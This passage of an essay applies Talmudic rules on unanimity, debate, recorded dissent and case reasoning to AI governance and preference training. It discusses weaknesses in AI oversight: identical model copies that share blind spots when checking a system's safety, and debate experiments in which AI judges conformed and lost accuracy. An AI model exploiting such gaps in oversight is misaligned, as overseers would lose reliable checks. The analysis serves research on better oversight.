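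The rabbis' rules for capital trials make it hard to convict an innocent person, but they also make it easier for a guilty one to go free, which the rabbis accepted because a life was at stake. They wanted less caution in commerce. The Mishnah commentator Bartenura explains that judges question witnesses less closely about loans because lenders might otherwise stop lending. An AI company could, for example, require a larger majority to release a dangerous model than to delay it, hear from junior staff first, and leave routine decisions to a simpler process.

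Nobody can check how well the procedure worked. *Sanhedrin 36a-b* (2017) notes that the courts had already stopped trying capital cases by the time Rabbi Judah the Prince edited the Mishnah. They left no record of verdicts to compare with the facts.

### When every judge votes to convict

Rav Kahana gives a rule in Sanhedrin 17a, not found in the Mishnah, that if all the judges find the defendant guilty, they acquit him. In the Talmud's explanation, the court waits overnight so that somebody may think of a point in the defendant's favour. If every judge already considers him guilty, nobody will look for one, and the delay serves no purpose. This explanation is narrower than the use Hoze made of the rule, which he cited to show how strongly the tradition guards against convicting the innocent.

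That still leaves a puzzle, because there may have been nothing to find. *The Unanimous Verdict According to the Talmud* (Glatt, 2013) collects several attempts to solve it. Zvi Hirsch Chajes, a nineteenth-century scholar, pointed to the requirement that judges be able to defend the indefensible, so if none of the 23 has made a case for the defendant, they haven't done their job. Judah Loew of Prague, in the sixteenth century, thought the court existed mainly to look for innocence, and that judges who fail to look are not acting as a court. Two Hasidic leaders started from the idea that punishment cleanses the soul. Menachem Mendel Schneerson said that a man whom everyone condemns doesn't deserve to be cleansed by human hands. Menachem Mendel of Kotzk said that such a man no longer needs the punishment, because hearing every judge condemn him will bring him to repent.

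Maimonides changed the rule's wording in a way that may matter more. In his code, the court acquits when all the judges *open* the case by declaring the defendant guilty. Feldman, in *The Many Lessons of Justice Scalia’s Favorite Gemara*, reports that some scholars take this literally and think the rule is aimed at judges who make up their minds before any discussion. On their reading, a court that argues at length and then unanimously finds the defendant guilty may convict. Commentators also dispute whether the rule binds ordinary courts of 23 or only the high court of 71.

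Baruch Epstein, an early twentieth-century rabbi, rejected these defences. If the judges had failed, he asked, why not add more judges or send the case to another court, instead of releasing a murderer because his guilt was so clear? He preferred a reading that later writers attribute to the medieval scholar Meir Abulafia. The Aramaic word for "they acquit him" can also mean "they send him off", so perhaps a unanimous court sends the man to his execution without waiting overnight. Feldman notes that the surviving text of Abulafia's commentary doesn't clearly say this. Abraham's simpler answer to Epstein is that the court could punish the man outside the formal law in a really clear case.

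The rule may therefore free a man whom everyone considers guilty, or it may hasten his execution. People who quote it as ancient wisdom about groupthink are assuming the first reading, which is disputed, although Maimonides accepted it.

### Why too much agreement can be a warning

In *If They All Convicted Him — He Is Acquitted*, Abraham gives what he calls the accepted explanation for acquitting a defendant whom all 23 judges vote to convict. Almost every case has something that a lenient judge could use to argue for acquittal, so if none of the judges does, the judgment may be biased. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) turn this intuition into a probability model in *Too good to be true*.

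If judges make their mistakes independently, every extra vote to convict is further evidence of guilt. But suppose there is also a small chance that a shared fault, such as a forged document or a common prejudice, makes them all vote to convict whatever the truth is. Independent judges rarely all agree, because sooner or later one of them makes a mistake, so the more unanimous votes there are, the more likely it is that a shared fault explains them.

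Let *c* be the chance of a shared fault, *g* the chance that an honest judge votes to convict a guilty person, and *h* the chance that an honest judge votes to convict an innocent one. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt after *n* unanimous votes is A ÷ (A + B), where

A = (1 − *c*) × *g*ⁿ + *c*

B = (1 − *c*) × *h*ⁿ + *c*

If *c* = 0.01, *g* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.2, then with one judge A is 0.901 and B is 0.208, so the probability of guilt is about 0.81. With five judges, A is 0.595 and B is 0.0103, and the probability of guilt rises to 0.98. With 23 judges, A is 0.098 and B is still about 0.010, so the probability of guilt falls to 0.91. The chance that a shared fault is at work is then about 19%, up from 1% before the vote. If no such fault were possible, 23 votes would leave about one chance in a quadrillion that the defendant was innocent.

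This explains why unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks, but a 91% chance of guilt isn't obviously a reason to let someone go. Defending Rav Kahana's rule requires comparing unanimity with the votes on which the court does convict. Gunn and colleagues take their figures for the Sanhedrin from research on modern juries, with *g* at 0.75 and *h* at 0.14, and assume that under a shared fault each judge votes to convict 95% of the time. The table compares the two sets of figures, each with a 1% chance of a fault.

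| Votes to convict, out of 23 | Probability of guilt, worked example | Probability of guilt, figures from Gunn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.22 | over 0.999 |
| 14 | 0.91 | over 0.999 |
| 22 | over 0.999 | 0.79 |
| 23 | 0.91 | 0.59 |

With the jury figures, the rule of releasing a defendant on a unanimous guilty vote makes sense, because every vote that allows a conviction is stronger evidence of guilt than a unanimous one. In the worked example, however, the court would convict on a vote of 13 to 10, when the defendant is probably innocent, and release him on a unanimous vote, when he is probably guilty. The statistical defence of the rule therefore depends on how often honest judges voted to convict the innocent or acquit the guilty, and nobody knows those rates for the ancient court.

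Gunn and colleagues warn that judges who talk to one another don't vote independently. Their model suits Maimonides' version of the rule better, because opinions formed before any discussion are closer to independent. It suits police line-ups better still, because witnesses don't have to meet. Using error rates from an experiment with eyewitnesses, they calculate that if 1% of line-ups are biased against the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are still weaker evidence of guilt than three.

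A fault that all the judges share can also be deliberate. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* treats the rule against acting on unanimous convictions as a defence against a ruler who controls the court. Such a ruler can easily order every judge to convict, but the rule removes the reason to do so. In Dewan's model, a single dissent strengthens the case against the defendant because it shows that the judges were free to disagree. An obvious objection is that a clever ruler would tell one judge to dissent. Dewan replies that any verdict short of unanimity is harder for the ruler to arrange.

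AI developers face a similar problem when they use models to check other models. Suppose a company asks 23 copies of one model whether a new system is safe, and all of them say yes. The copies had the same training and probably have the same blind spots, so the last 22 answers add little to the first. Instead of rejecting the system, the company could do what Epstein wanted the court to do and bring in other judges, either people or models trained differently.

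### What experiments on debate have found

In AI safety, debate is a method for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Researchers hope that a judge who couldn't find the flaw in a wrong answer alone will recognise it once the opposing debater points it out.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate improves judgment with 507 people and a range of AI judges. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments. On each question, a judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

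Among people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer and took questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the opposing argument helped, although judges choosing between two statements would score 50% by guessing.

The AI judges did less well. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most other models' accuracy changed little when they judged without planted beliefs. The judges were deliberately weaker than the debaters, since debate is supposed to let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system.

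The results for groups are more directly relevant to the Sanhedrin. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of people who had read the same debate, giving more weight to confident votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after). When the judges were three copies of the same AI model, requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, and judges in the minority gave up their answer more than half the time.

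Panels of seven AI judges were more accurate when the judges were models from different companies. The accuracy of these mixed panels rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion, while that of panels of seven identical models fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the identical panels, outnumbered judges who were right changed their minds more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong, whereas in the mixed panels those who were wrong changed their minds more often. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no significant difference.

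On this evidence, the Mishnah's court was sensible to require a majority rather than full agreement. Its long night of discussion looks less useful, at least for judges who think alike. But the experiment's participants talked for ten minutes at most about questions that meant little to them, while the Mishnah's judges had all night to consider a case in which a man's life was at stake.

Longer debates can also become repetitive. Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, had four AI models hold eight-turn debates on 71 motions in six languages, and found that arguments resembled earlier ones more closely as the debates went on. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because later speakers have more arguments to overlap with, but debates with more overlap also tended to get lower marks from a separate AI judge. Telling each speaker to contribute something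 new reduced the overlap. The rabbis' question "Isn't that obvious?" also discourages repetition.

All these debaters argued for assigned positions. Companies do something similar when they appoint a devil's advocate, and research on human groups suggests that this is a poor substitute for real disagreement. In experiments published in 2001 by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues, people came up with more and better ideas when they faced someone who sincerely disagreed than when they faced someone assigned to disagree.

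Rabbis have argued over the same issue. The Or HaChaim, an eighteenth-century commentary, asks whether a judge who believes the defendant is guilty, and sees that all his colleagues agree, may vote for acquittal so that the vote isn't unanimous and the conviction stands. Feldman reports that the commentary forbids this and also forbids a lone doubter to vote "guilty" to trigger the acquittal, since a judge has to say what he thinks. In Dewan's model, by contrast, a judge who wants a conviction has good reason to vote falsely for acquittal. His dissent would still show that nobody controlled the court, but not that anyone had looked for a defence.

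### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk who grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family, thinks the tradition's love of questions is misleading. In *Avoiding Your Belief’s Real Weak Points*, a 2007 essay, he writes that Modern Orthodox Jews may doubt but are "not allowed to successfully doubt". He says they notice contradictions in order to explain them away, and admire whoever finds the most ingenious explanation. When they question their faith, they choose points for which they have comforting answers, and avoid ones like God's killing of the firstborn children of Egypt. Yudkowsky says people in general, not only religious Jews, test their beliefs where they are strongest and stop at the first reassuring reply.

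The dispute over the unanimity rule supports his view. Epstein saw that the rule seemed unjust and showed the flaws in the usual defences of it. But he adopted a translation that gave Rav Kahana's sentence the opposite meaning rather than conclude that Rav Kahana was wrong.

Some rabbinic texts do raise painful questions. Oren draws on the scholar Dov Weiss, who found that rabbis of the sixth and seventh centuries began to protest against God's injustice through the words they gave biblical characters. In Eruvin 13b, the schools of Hillel and Shammai argue for two and a half years over whether it would have been better if human beings had never been created, then vote that it would. Even then, nobody proposes that the commandments are no longer binding.

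The best reply to Yudkowsky is that a procedure can settle questions well within a framework even if it can't test the framework itself. Judges in a murder trial, for example, don't debate whether murder should be a crime. Such a procedure is enough for a company that only wants a better way to decide whether a particular model is ready for release. If the doubt is about whether the company should be building such models at all, it needs something more, since everyone taking part in the decision may have taken the job because they believed it should. Yudkowsky's argument suggests that such a group won't raise the question itself, so someone from outside will have to. The Mishnah's court allowed for this in a modest way by letting anyone present speak for the defendant.

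## What is gained by recording minority opinions?

The editors of the Mishnah usually recorded minority opinions. In tractate Eduyot, the rabbis ask why they keep them, since the law follows the majority.

The Mishnah's main answer, in Eduyot 1:5, is that a later court may prefer the lone opinion and rely on it. Normally a court may overturn an earlier court's decision only if it is greater in both wisdom and number. Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Eduyot.1.5* interprets the passage to mean that a later court can adopt a recorded dissent without meeting this requirement. According to the commentary, however, the wording is cryptic and others explain it differently.

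In the next paragraph, Rabbi Judah gives almost the opposite reason, that the record exists to stop a rejected opinion from coming back. If someone claims to have received an old tradition, people can tell him, as *Mishnayos Eduyos Perek 1 Mishnah 6* translates it, that he heard the refuted opinion of such-and-such a rabbi.

The two reasons require recording different information. A judge who might revive an opinion needs to know the argument for it, while someone who only wants to recognise it needs to know who held it and that it was rejected. The Mishnah often leaves out the arguments, so it suits Rabbi Judah's purpose better.

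### Hillel and Shammai

Hillel and Shammai taught around the beginning of the Common Era, and their followers kept disagreeing for generations. Even the founders were sometimes overruled. Eduyot 1:4, in the translation on Sefaria, explains that their losing opinions are recorded to teach people not to insist on their own views, since these two great teachers did not insist on theirs.

The best-known statement about the two schools is in Eruvin 13b. For three years each school claimed that the law agreed with it. Then a heavenly voice announced that "both these and those are the words of the living God", but that the law follows the school of Hillel. The rabbis ask why one side won if both positions are God's words. Their answer, in Hadran's *Eruvin 13*, is that Hillel's followers were agreeable and patient, taught their opponents' rulings as well as their own, and put their opponents' rulings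 first.

The example concerns a man who sits in a *sukkah*, the temporary hut of the autumn festival, with his table inside the house. Shammai's school says he has not fulfilled the commandment, and Hillel's says he has. Hillel's school points out that elders of both schools once visited a rabbi who was sitting in just this way. Shammai's school replies that the visitors told the rabbi he had never properly kept the commandment. The rabbis chose this story to illustrate the humility of Hillel's school, the winning side, but it ends with the reply from Shammai's school.

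According to *These and Those Are the Words of the Living God, but …*, the scholars of the Jerusalem Talmud cited the saying for the ruling in Hillel's favour and gave little weight to the part about both schools. The Babylonian Talmud kept both halves.

Some disputes between the schools of Hillel and Shammai were hard to live with because they affected who could marry whom. Suppose a man dies childless and leaves two wives. Under Torah law, his brother normally marries one of the widows. If one of them is the brother's own daughter, he can't marry her. Shammai's school lets him marry the other widow, but Hillel's school forbids it and considers any child of that marriage a *mamzer*, a person who may not marry most other Jews. Yet the Mishnah reports that the two schools went on marrying into each other's families.

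In Hadran's *Yevamot 14*, the rabbis try to work out how this was possible. Resh Lakish thinks Shammai's school never acted on its own rulings, but Rabbi Yohanan thinks it did. One defence of Rabbi Yohanan's position is that a majority counts only when the two sides are equally wise, and Shammai's school was sharper. If Shammai's school did act on its rulings, Hillel's families were running a serious risk. According to the Talmud, Shammai's school warned them when a prospective bride or groom came from one of the disputed marriages, and Hillel's side withdrew from the match. The rabbis conclude that the schools did the same with utensils and food whose ritual purity was in dispute.

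Peace between the two schools depended on each telling the other about cases the other would judge differently. Each school kept its own rule but tracked these cases.

The rabbis still worried about splitting the people into factions, which they read Deuteronomy as prohibiting. Abaye thought the prohibition ruled out two courts in one city giving opposite rulings. Rava allowed that and objected only when members of a single court ruled differently. To avoid such division, Rabbi Abbahu followed local rulings, moving a burnt-out lamp on the Sabbath only in towns whose rabbi permitted it. He explained the change to his servant so that the man wouldn't draw the wrong lesson.

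### Relying on the losing side in an emergency

A rejected view can also be useful when following the majority would cause too much hardship. In Niddah 6a, Rabbi Judah the Prince, the editor of the Mishnah, follows a lenient opinion of Rabbi Eliezer about ritual impurity. He then remembers, the Talmud explains, how many rabbis disagreed with Rabbi Eliezer, and says that Rabbi Eliezer is worthy of being relied on in pressing circumstances.

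Moses Isserles, the annotator of the *Shulchan Aruch*, faced a case of this kind in sixteenth-century Kraków. He writes in *Responsum* that a man who had lost all his money betrothed his elder daughter and then died. Her relatives ignored her, except for an uncle who took her in. The wedding was due on a Friday afternoon, but when the day came there was no sign of a dowry. CCAR's *Wedding on Saturday Before Dark*, an American Reform responsum, recounts that the two sides argued about the dowry until people were walking home from the synagogue. By then the Sabbath had begun, when Jewish law does not ordinarily allow weddings. Isserles had the canopy put up and married the couple.

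Isserles relied on Rabbenu Tam, a twelfth-century French authority who held that the sages permitted a Sabbath betrothal in cases of great distress. Zemer, in *Rabbinic-lay relations in Jewish law*, quotes Isserles's view that no emergency could be greater than the public shaming of an orphan. Isserles wrote the responsum to answer people who complained that he had desecrated the Sabbath. In his note to the *Shulchan Aruch*, he said that the permission is not the normal law.

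Not everyone accepts a claim of emergency. In spring 2020, when Israel's government banned visits to relatives for Passover, a group of Sephardic rabbis allowed families to hold the ritual meal over Zoom. The ruling, which Dunner translates in *The Zoom Seder Controversy*, presented this as a single exception and discussed the danger that people would use it again without need. The rabbis argued that most Sephardic and North African authorities had permitted switching on electricity on a festival, so they did not think they were relying on a minority opinion. The Forward's *Videoconference seders are taboo, Israel’s chief rabbinate says* reported that the chief rabbis rejected the ruling and that many of the signers withdrew their names.

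### Did the rabbis believe in more than one right answer?

People can preserve both sides of an argument without thinking that both are right. Richard Hidary and Christine Hayes, two scholars of the Talmud, agree that the rabbis sometimes let people follow either of two rulings, but they disagree about whether this permission shows that the rabbis thought both rulings were correct.

Hidary's *Right Answers Revisited* looks at five passages in which the rabbis say that a person who follows either side of a dispute has acted properly. One concerns the *Shema*, a declaration of faith that Jews recite morning and evening. Shammai's school requires people to lie down for it in the evening and stand in the morning, while Hillel's school accepts any posture. A worshipper who wanted to be safe could follow Shammai and satisfy both. Hidary argues that if the rabbis had thought only one school was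 right and weren't sure which, they would have required the safe course.

Hidary contrasts the *Shema* case with that of a traveller who has lost count of the days. Rava tells the traveller to limit his work every day to what he needs to stay alive, because one of those days really is the Sabbath. When the rabbis believe there is a single right answer but can't find it, they become cautious. They weren't cautious about the *Shema*, so Hidary infers that at least some of them accepted both answers.

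Hayes, in *Theoretical Pluralism in the Talmud*, replies that the rabbis had other reasons to avoid the safe course. Students who saw a teacher following the stricter practice might take it for settled law. More fundamentally, she argues that the rabbis distinguished "this is the law" from "this is correct". In the story of the oven of Akhnai, the majority overrules a view that God endorses. Her *A Response to the SBL Forum* (2016) gives the example of the calendar, where rabbis sometimes see the new moon, know that the month has begun, and declare that it begins tomorrow. A passage from her book *What's Divine About Divine Law*, included in Jewish Theological Seminary's *Sources for Hard Cases* (2026), describes rabbinic law as "divine and divorced from truth".

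This affects how to read Eduyot. Hidary thinks a later court may revive a losing opinion because the opinion was still true in theory. Hayes points out that the Mishnah doesn't mention theoretical truth. A later court might revive the opinion because circumstances have changed, or for moral reasons, even if no one thinks it was right all along.

Hayes is more convincing about the five passages, since Hidary concedes that they do not explicitly address the question. But she accepts that other rabbinic statements affirm several right answers, and she calls the difference between them one of degree. The rabbis were also not uniformly tolerant. Sefaria's *Jewish Law and the Politics of Disagreement* includes Rav Nahman bar Yitzhak's opinion that anyone who follows Shammai's school deserves death.

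An institution doesn't need to settle whether there is exactly one right answer in order to keep dissents. Even people who are sure there is may have picked the wrong one. Hayes quotes the medieval Talmudist Isaac Campanton as saying that people reach the truth by raising doubts and objections.

Hoze applies these texts directly to AI. He reads Eruvin 13b as declaring opposing positions "simultaneously valid", and calls it a "design requirement" that AI systems used across cultures maintain several valid perspectives. Hidary also favours this reading of the passage, but it needs more defence than Hoze gives it. Hoze also quotes the reason in Eduyot 1:5 without Rabbi Judah's reason, and so omits the possibility that a view may be kept partly to make sure nobody follows it.

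### The rebellious elder

The rabbis limited dissent once it became action. Mishnah Sanhedrin 11:2 describes a scholar who disagrees with his colleagues and takes the dispute through a series of courts in Jerusalem, ending with the high court in the Temple. As translated in Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Sanhedrin.11.2*, he may go home after losing and teach exactly what he taught before, but if he gives a practical ruling against the high court, he has committed a capital crime. The Talmud, as translated on Sefaria, narrows this, making him liable only if he or others act on the ruling. A student who gives the same ruling is exempt, presumably because nobody should have treated it as authoritative.

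Akavya ben Mahalalel shows what a dissenter could do within the rules. His colleagues offered him a high position on the court if he would retract four opinions, and he refused. But on his deathbed he told his son to give them up. When the son asked why he had not done so himself, Akavya answered, in *Mishnayos Eduyos Perek 5 Mishnah 7*, that he and his opponents had each heard their traditions from many teachers, so both sides were right to stand firm. The son had heard his father's tradition from one man and the opposing one from many, so he had weaker evidence for the same opinions. In Sanhedrin 88a the rabbis ask why nobody put Akavya to death as a rebellious elder, and one answer is that he never told anyone to act on his views.

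The rabbis thought some of this disagreement was unhealthy. In Sanhedrin 88b, Rabbi Yose recalls a time when the courts settled every question. He says that as the schools of Hillel and Shammai filled up with students who had not trained properly, disputes multiplied and the Torah became like two Torahs.

### Publishing dissents about AI systems

Hoze doesn't explain how an AI institution would keep its minority opinions, so the following applications are only illustrations.

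Suppose nine reviewers at an AI company vote seven to two to release a model. The two dissenters think the test of its hacking ability understated the risk, because the testers gave it no access to ordinary software tools. If the company records their objection and what evidence would answer it, reviewers who reopen the question six months later can start by checking whether that evidence now exists. If it records only the vote, they have to discover the problem again. The company could also follow Eduyot 1:5 and make it easier for a later panel to reverse the decision on a ground the dissenters had raised than on a new one.

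Some public bodies already record some dissent. Members of the US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, can attach dissenting statements to its accident reports. International standards bodies such as ISO work by consensus, which they define as the absence of sustained opposition on important points rather than unanimity. Their published standards don't normally include unsuccessful objections, so a company reading an AI testing standard can't tell which requirements were barely agreed.

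Published dissents can also be misused. A company that wants to skip an expensive safeguard will look for the expert who once called it unnecessary. Isserles's conduct suggests conditions for relying on a losing view. He identified a specific emergency, explained in writing which authority he relied on, and told later readers that the ordinary rule still stood. A regulator could ask for the same and set an expiry date for the exception.

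The rule about the elder would let an engineer who lost a safety argument keep making it to colleagues, but not switch off a safeguard or release a model on her own authority. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic similarly lets a model object to something and decline to take part, but asks it not to undermine human oversight. The elder, however, could argue his case before several courts before he had to obey. A company that wants the same obedience from its staff should let them appeal to someone who doesn't report to the people they disagree with.

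### How training loses the minority

Disagreement also disappears from the data that developers use to train models. In one common method, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

Suppose 100 people compare two AI replies to a question about a religious custom. Seventy prefer the blunt reply, A, and thirty prefer the more respectful one, B. If the developers keep only the majority's choice, they record a single entry, "A is better", just as they would if all 100 had chosen A.

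The usual formula for the reward model is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*d*))

where *d* is A's score minus B's. With all 100 votes, the best fit is a probability of 0.7, which makes *d* = ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. With only the majority label, training pushes the probability towards 1, and *d* keeps growing until some other part of the process stops it.

Keeping the votes is not enough, because the minority opinion can be lost again at the next step. A chatbot that always gives the highest-scoring reply will give A every time, however small the gap *d* between the scores of A and B. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, for moving too far from the original model. If the original model was equally likely to give either reply, the odds of A over B after training are e^(*d*/β).

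| Data kept | Chance of A when β = 1 | Chance of A when β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | close to 100% | close to 100% |
| All 100 votes | 70% | 99.98% |

Only the combination of full votes and a strong penalty preserves the split, and developers often use values of β nearer to 0.1.

A vote count also doesn't show who cast the votes. Thirty people might have chosen B because the question was a close call, or because they all belong to the religion it concerns. In the second case, the same people may be outvoted on every question about their religion, and a list of percentages wouldn't show it. The editors of the Mishnah attached names to opinions, so later readers could follow one rabbi's views across many subjects. Developers could do the same for raters by giving each one an anonymous code, although detailed records make people easier to identify.

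A model also should not always reproduce the split. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, a 2024 paper by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, distinguishes between laying out the range of reasonable answers, adopting a particular viewpoint when a user asks for it, and answering in the same proportions as some population. Matching a population's proportions would be absurd for a question about a safe dose of a drug. If 30% of raters get the dose wrong, the developers should keep the wrong answer only in Rabbi Judah's way, marked as rejected so that the model learns to recognise it. For the religious custom, explaining both attitudes would usually be better than giving seven users in ten a blunt reply and the other three a respectful one.

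Recent experiments suggest that preserving disagreement can help, at least on some measures. For a 2025 study of pluralistic values in alignment, Dalia Ali and colleagues collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Training that preserved the raters' disagreements reduced toxic output by roughly 53% more than training on majority votes. Men also rated the same responses as 18% less toxic than women did, so a developer who trains on one group's ratings adopts that group's standard of toxicity, perhaps without noticing.

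Differences in values are hard to tell from mistakes. Hoze cites a 2025 analysis of Anthropic's alignment data in which annotators and experts agreed about 70% of the time, and concludes that nearly a third of alignment decisions are contested. But some of those disagreements may come from annotators misreading the question. Asking a model to take another viewpoint doesn't always work. Hoze also cites a test of five GPT models whose answers leaned towards the values of English-speaking Protestant countries. Prompting the models to answer from another country's perspective failed to correct this for 19–29% of the countries tested.

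Preferences can also be lost before anyone votes. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), by Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. When the answers on offer are nearly alike, raters cannot express a preference for something different, and keeping every vote will not recover it. The paper's remedy was to generate deliberately varied answers before asking people to choose.

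## Can reasoning from old cases govern systems nobody foresaw?

A record of past rulings and dissents is useful only if people can apply it to situations nobody foresaw. The rabbis of the Talmud left no ruling on electricity or lab-grown meat, and today's lawmakers can't write detailed rules for AI systems that don't exist yet. Rabbis fill such gaps mainly by case reasoning, which means deciding a new case by how it resembles and differs from settled ones. Some researchers now want AI models to reason in a similar way.

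### How the rabbis extend a ruling

A short argument in Kiddushin 5a shows the main techniques. In Talmudic law, betrothal binds a couple to each other, and a later ceremony under a canopy completes the marriage. The Mishnah lists three ways for a man to betroth a woman: with money, with a document or by intercourse. Rav Huna argues that the canopy can also betroth. Money can betroth even though it can't complete a marriage, so the canopy, which does complete one, must surely be able to betroth. The rabbis call this kind of argument, from a lesser case to a greater one, *kal va-homer* ("light and heavy").

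One way to defeat a *kal va-homer* is to show that the supposedly lesser case is stronger in some other respect. Money, for instance, can redeem property that someone has dedicated to the Temple, and perhaps that power explains why it betroths. But intercourse redeems nothing and still betroths. Intercourse also has a special power, binding a childless man's widow to his brother, but money betroths without it. Since neither power can be the reason, the rabbis look for what money and intercourse have in common. Both have legal effects elsewhere, and so does the wedding canopy, which suggests that it can betroth too. The rabbis often build a general rule from a shared feature in this way.

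Rava then distinguishes the cases. A canopy completes a marriage only for a couple who are already betrothed, so its effect on them is no evidence of what it would do for a couple who aren't. (Abaye defends Rav Huna, and the argument goes on.)

In 2009 Michael Abraham, the logician Dov Gabbay and the computer scientist Uri Schild published an algorithm for arguments like this one. Its input is a table of ones and zeros showing which act has which legal effect in the known rulings, with a blank for the disputed one. The algorithm tries both answers and selects the one that leaves a simpler pattern to explain. A new objection adds a row or column, which can reverse the result. A computer can carry out this reasoning, but people still have to decide what goes into the table. Rava's objection concerns that decision, because he denies that "completes a marriage" means the same thing for a couple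 who never betrothed.

A *kal va-homer* also can't support a conclusion stricter than the case it came from. The rabbis infer this rule in Bava Kamma 25a from the book of Numbers, where God says that if Miriam's father had spat in her face, she would have been in disgrace for seven days. An offence against God might then deserve fourteen, but she is shut out of the camp for seven. Suppose a regulator requires a security test for models that only answer questions, and reasons that models which act on their own need one all the more. Under the rabbis' rule, that argument supports only the same test. If these models are dangerous in a new way, the regulator needs a separate argument for a new test.

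### Three estates and one rule

The hardest part of case reasoning is working out which rule the old cases followed. The best-known Talmudic example is in Ketubot 93a. A man dies and leaves three widows, whose marriage contracts promise them 100, 200 and 300 dinars. All three contracts have the same date, according to *Mishnayos Kesuvos Perek 10 Mishnah 4*, so none of the widows has priority. The Mishnah gives the division for three sizes of estate:

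| Estate | Widow owed 100 | Widow owed 200 | Widow owed 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ |
| 200 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| 300 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The widows share an estate of 100 equally and an estate of 300 in proportion to their claims, but the division of 200 follows neither principle. The rabbis of the Gemara objected that the widow owed 100 has no claim on the second hundred, so she should get only a third of the first (Dafyomi.co.il, *Dividing an Estate to Pay Kesuvos*). Shmuel answered that the widow owed 200 must have promised in writing not to compete with her for that first hundred. This explains the numbers, but only by adding a fact that isn't in the Mishnah. In the eleventh century Isaac Alfasi wrote that his predecessors had discussed the passage at length and couldn't make sense of it.

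Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, found one rule that produces all three lines of the table. *Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* recounts that they turned the three estates into mathematical games, tried known solutions, and found that the nucleolus fitted. The nucleolus makes the complaint of the most dissatisfied group as small as possible. But David Schmeidler invented it in 1969, so Rabbi Nathan, the author of the Mishnah's ruling, can't have used it. Aumann and Maschler therefore looked for an explanation in the Talmud's own terms and found it in the contested garment of Bava Metzia 2a.

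The claimants to the garment split only the part that both of them claim. Under Aumann and Maschler's rule, any two widows must divide their combined share in the same way. For example, when the estate is 200, the widows owed 100 and 200 together receive 125. The widow owed 100 can't claim more than 100 of this, so she concedes 25, while the other widow claims all of it. They split the contested 100 equally, which gives 50 to the first and 50 + 25 = 75 to the second, as in the Mishnah. The rule also holds for every other pair in the table.

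For any given estate, only one division can pass. Suppose there were two, and that Leah got more in one and Rachel got more in the other. Under the garment rule, neither of two claimants gets less when the pair has more to share. So the division that gives Leah and Rachel at least as much in total as the other can't give either of them less, which contradicts the assumption.

The rule also covers estates that the Mishnah doesn't mention. The widows share equally until one has half of what she is owed, then she stops and the others continue. With an estate of 200, the smallest claimant stops at 50 and the other two share the remaining 150. An estate of 300 is half the total debt, so each widow gets half her claim, which is why that division looks proportional. Above 300, the same procedure divides the losses.

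So a set of examples can contain a precise rule that readers miss for more than a thousand years. But the same examples can fit several rules. Suppose the estate is 150. Aumann and Maschler's rule gives each widow 50, while taking the midpoint between the Mishnah's answers for 100 and 200 gives them about 42, 54 and 54. Both methods reproduce the Mishnah's three divisions. The garment rule, which comes from a case in another tractate, counts against the midpoint method. The widows owed 100 and 200 would have about 96 between them, and each would claim all of it, so the garment rule would require equal shares rather than 42 and 54.

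Nobody knows whether Rabbi Nathan had Aumann and Maschler's rule in mind, and later authorities adopted a different one. Maimonides has creditors share equally until the smallest debt is paid in full, so the three widows would each get 66⅔ from an estate of 200.

Machine learning has the same difficulty. Moshe Koppel, an Israeli computer scientist and Talmud scholar, explains in Mosaic that a large neural network can find a pattern that fits all its training examples but fails on new ones. He compares this to a conspiracy theory, which explains every loose end but predicts nothing. The risk is greater when there are fewer training examples.

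### Judges, models and precedents

Caputo's 2025 law review article *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that judges and AI models face this problem in the same form. A judge finds a pattern in earlier decisions and extends it to the dispute in court, much as a language model finds patterns in its training data and extends them to a new prompt. In both situations, the earlier material may support several answers.

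Caputo points to *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, an English case that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin made famous. Earlier courts had compensated people for the shock of witnessing an accident to a relative. Mrs McLoughlin was at home when a crash killed one of her children and injured the rest of her family, and she saw them in hospital about two hours later. The precedents fitted both a rule covering only people at the scene and a rule covering anyone whose shock was foreseeable. Caputo says judges choose between such rules by considering justice, policy or principle, and that alignment researchers are looking for something to guide a model's choices in the same way.

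The comparison between a judge and a model is weaker after the decision is made. A judge publishes reasons, which later judges can follow, narrow or reject. A model's answer to one user doesn't normally bind its answer to the next, and its training data contains a lot of text that nobody approved as a good decision.

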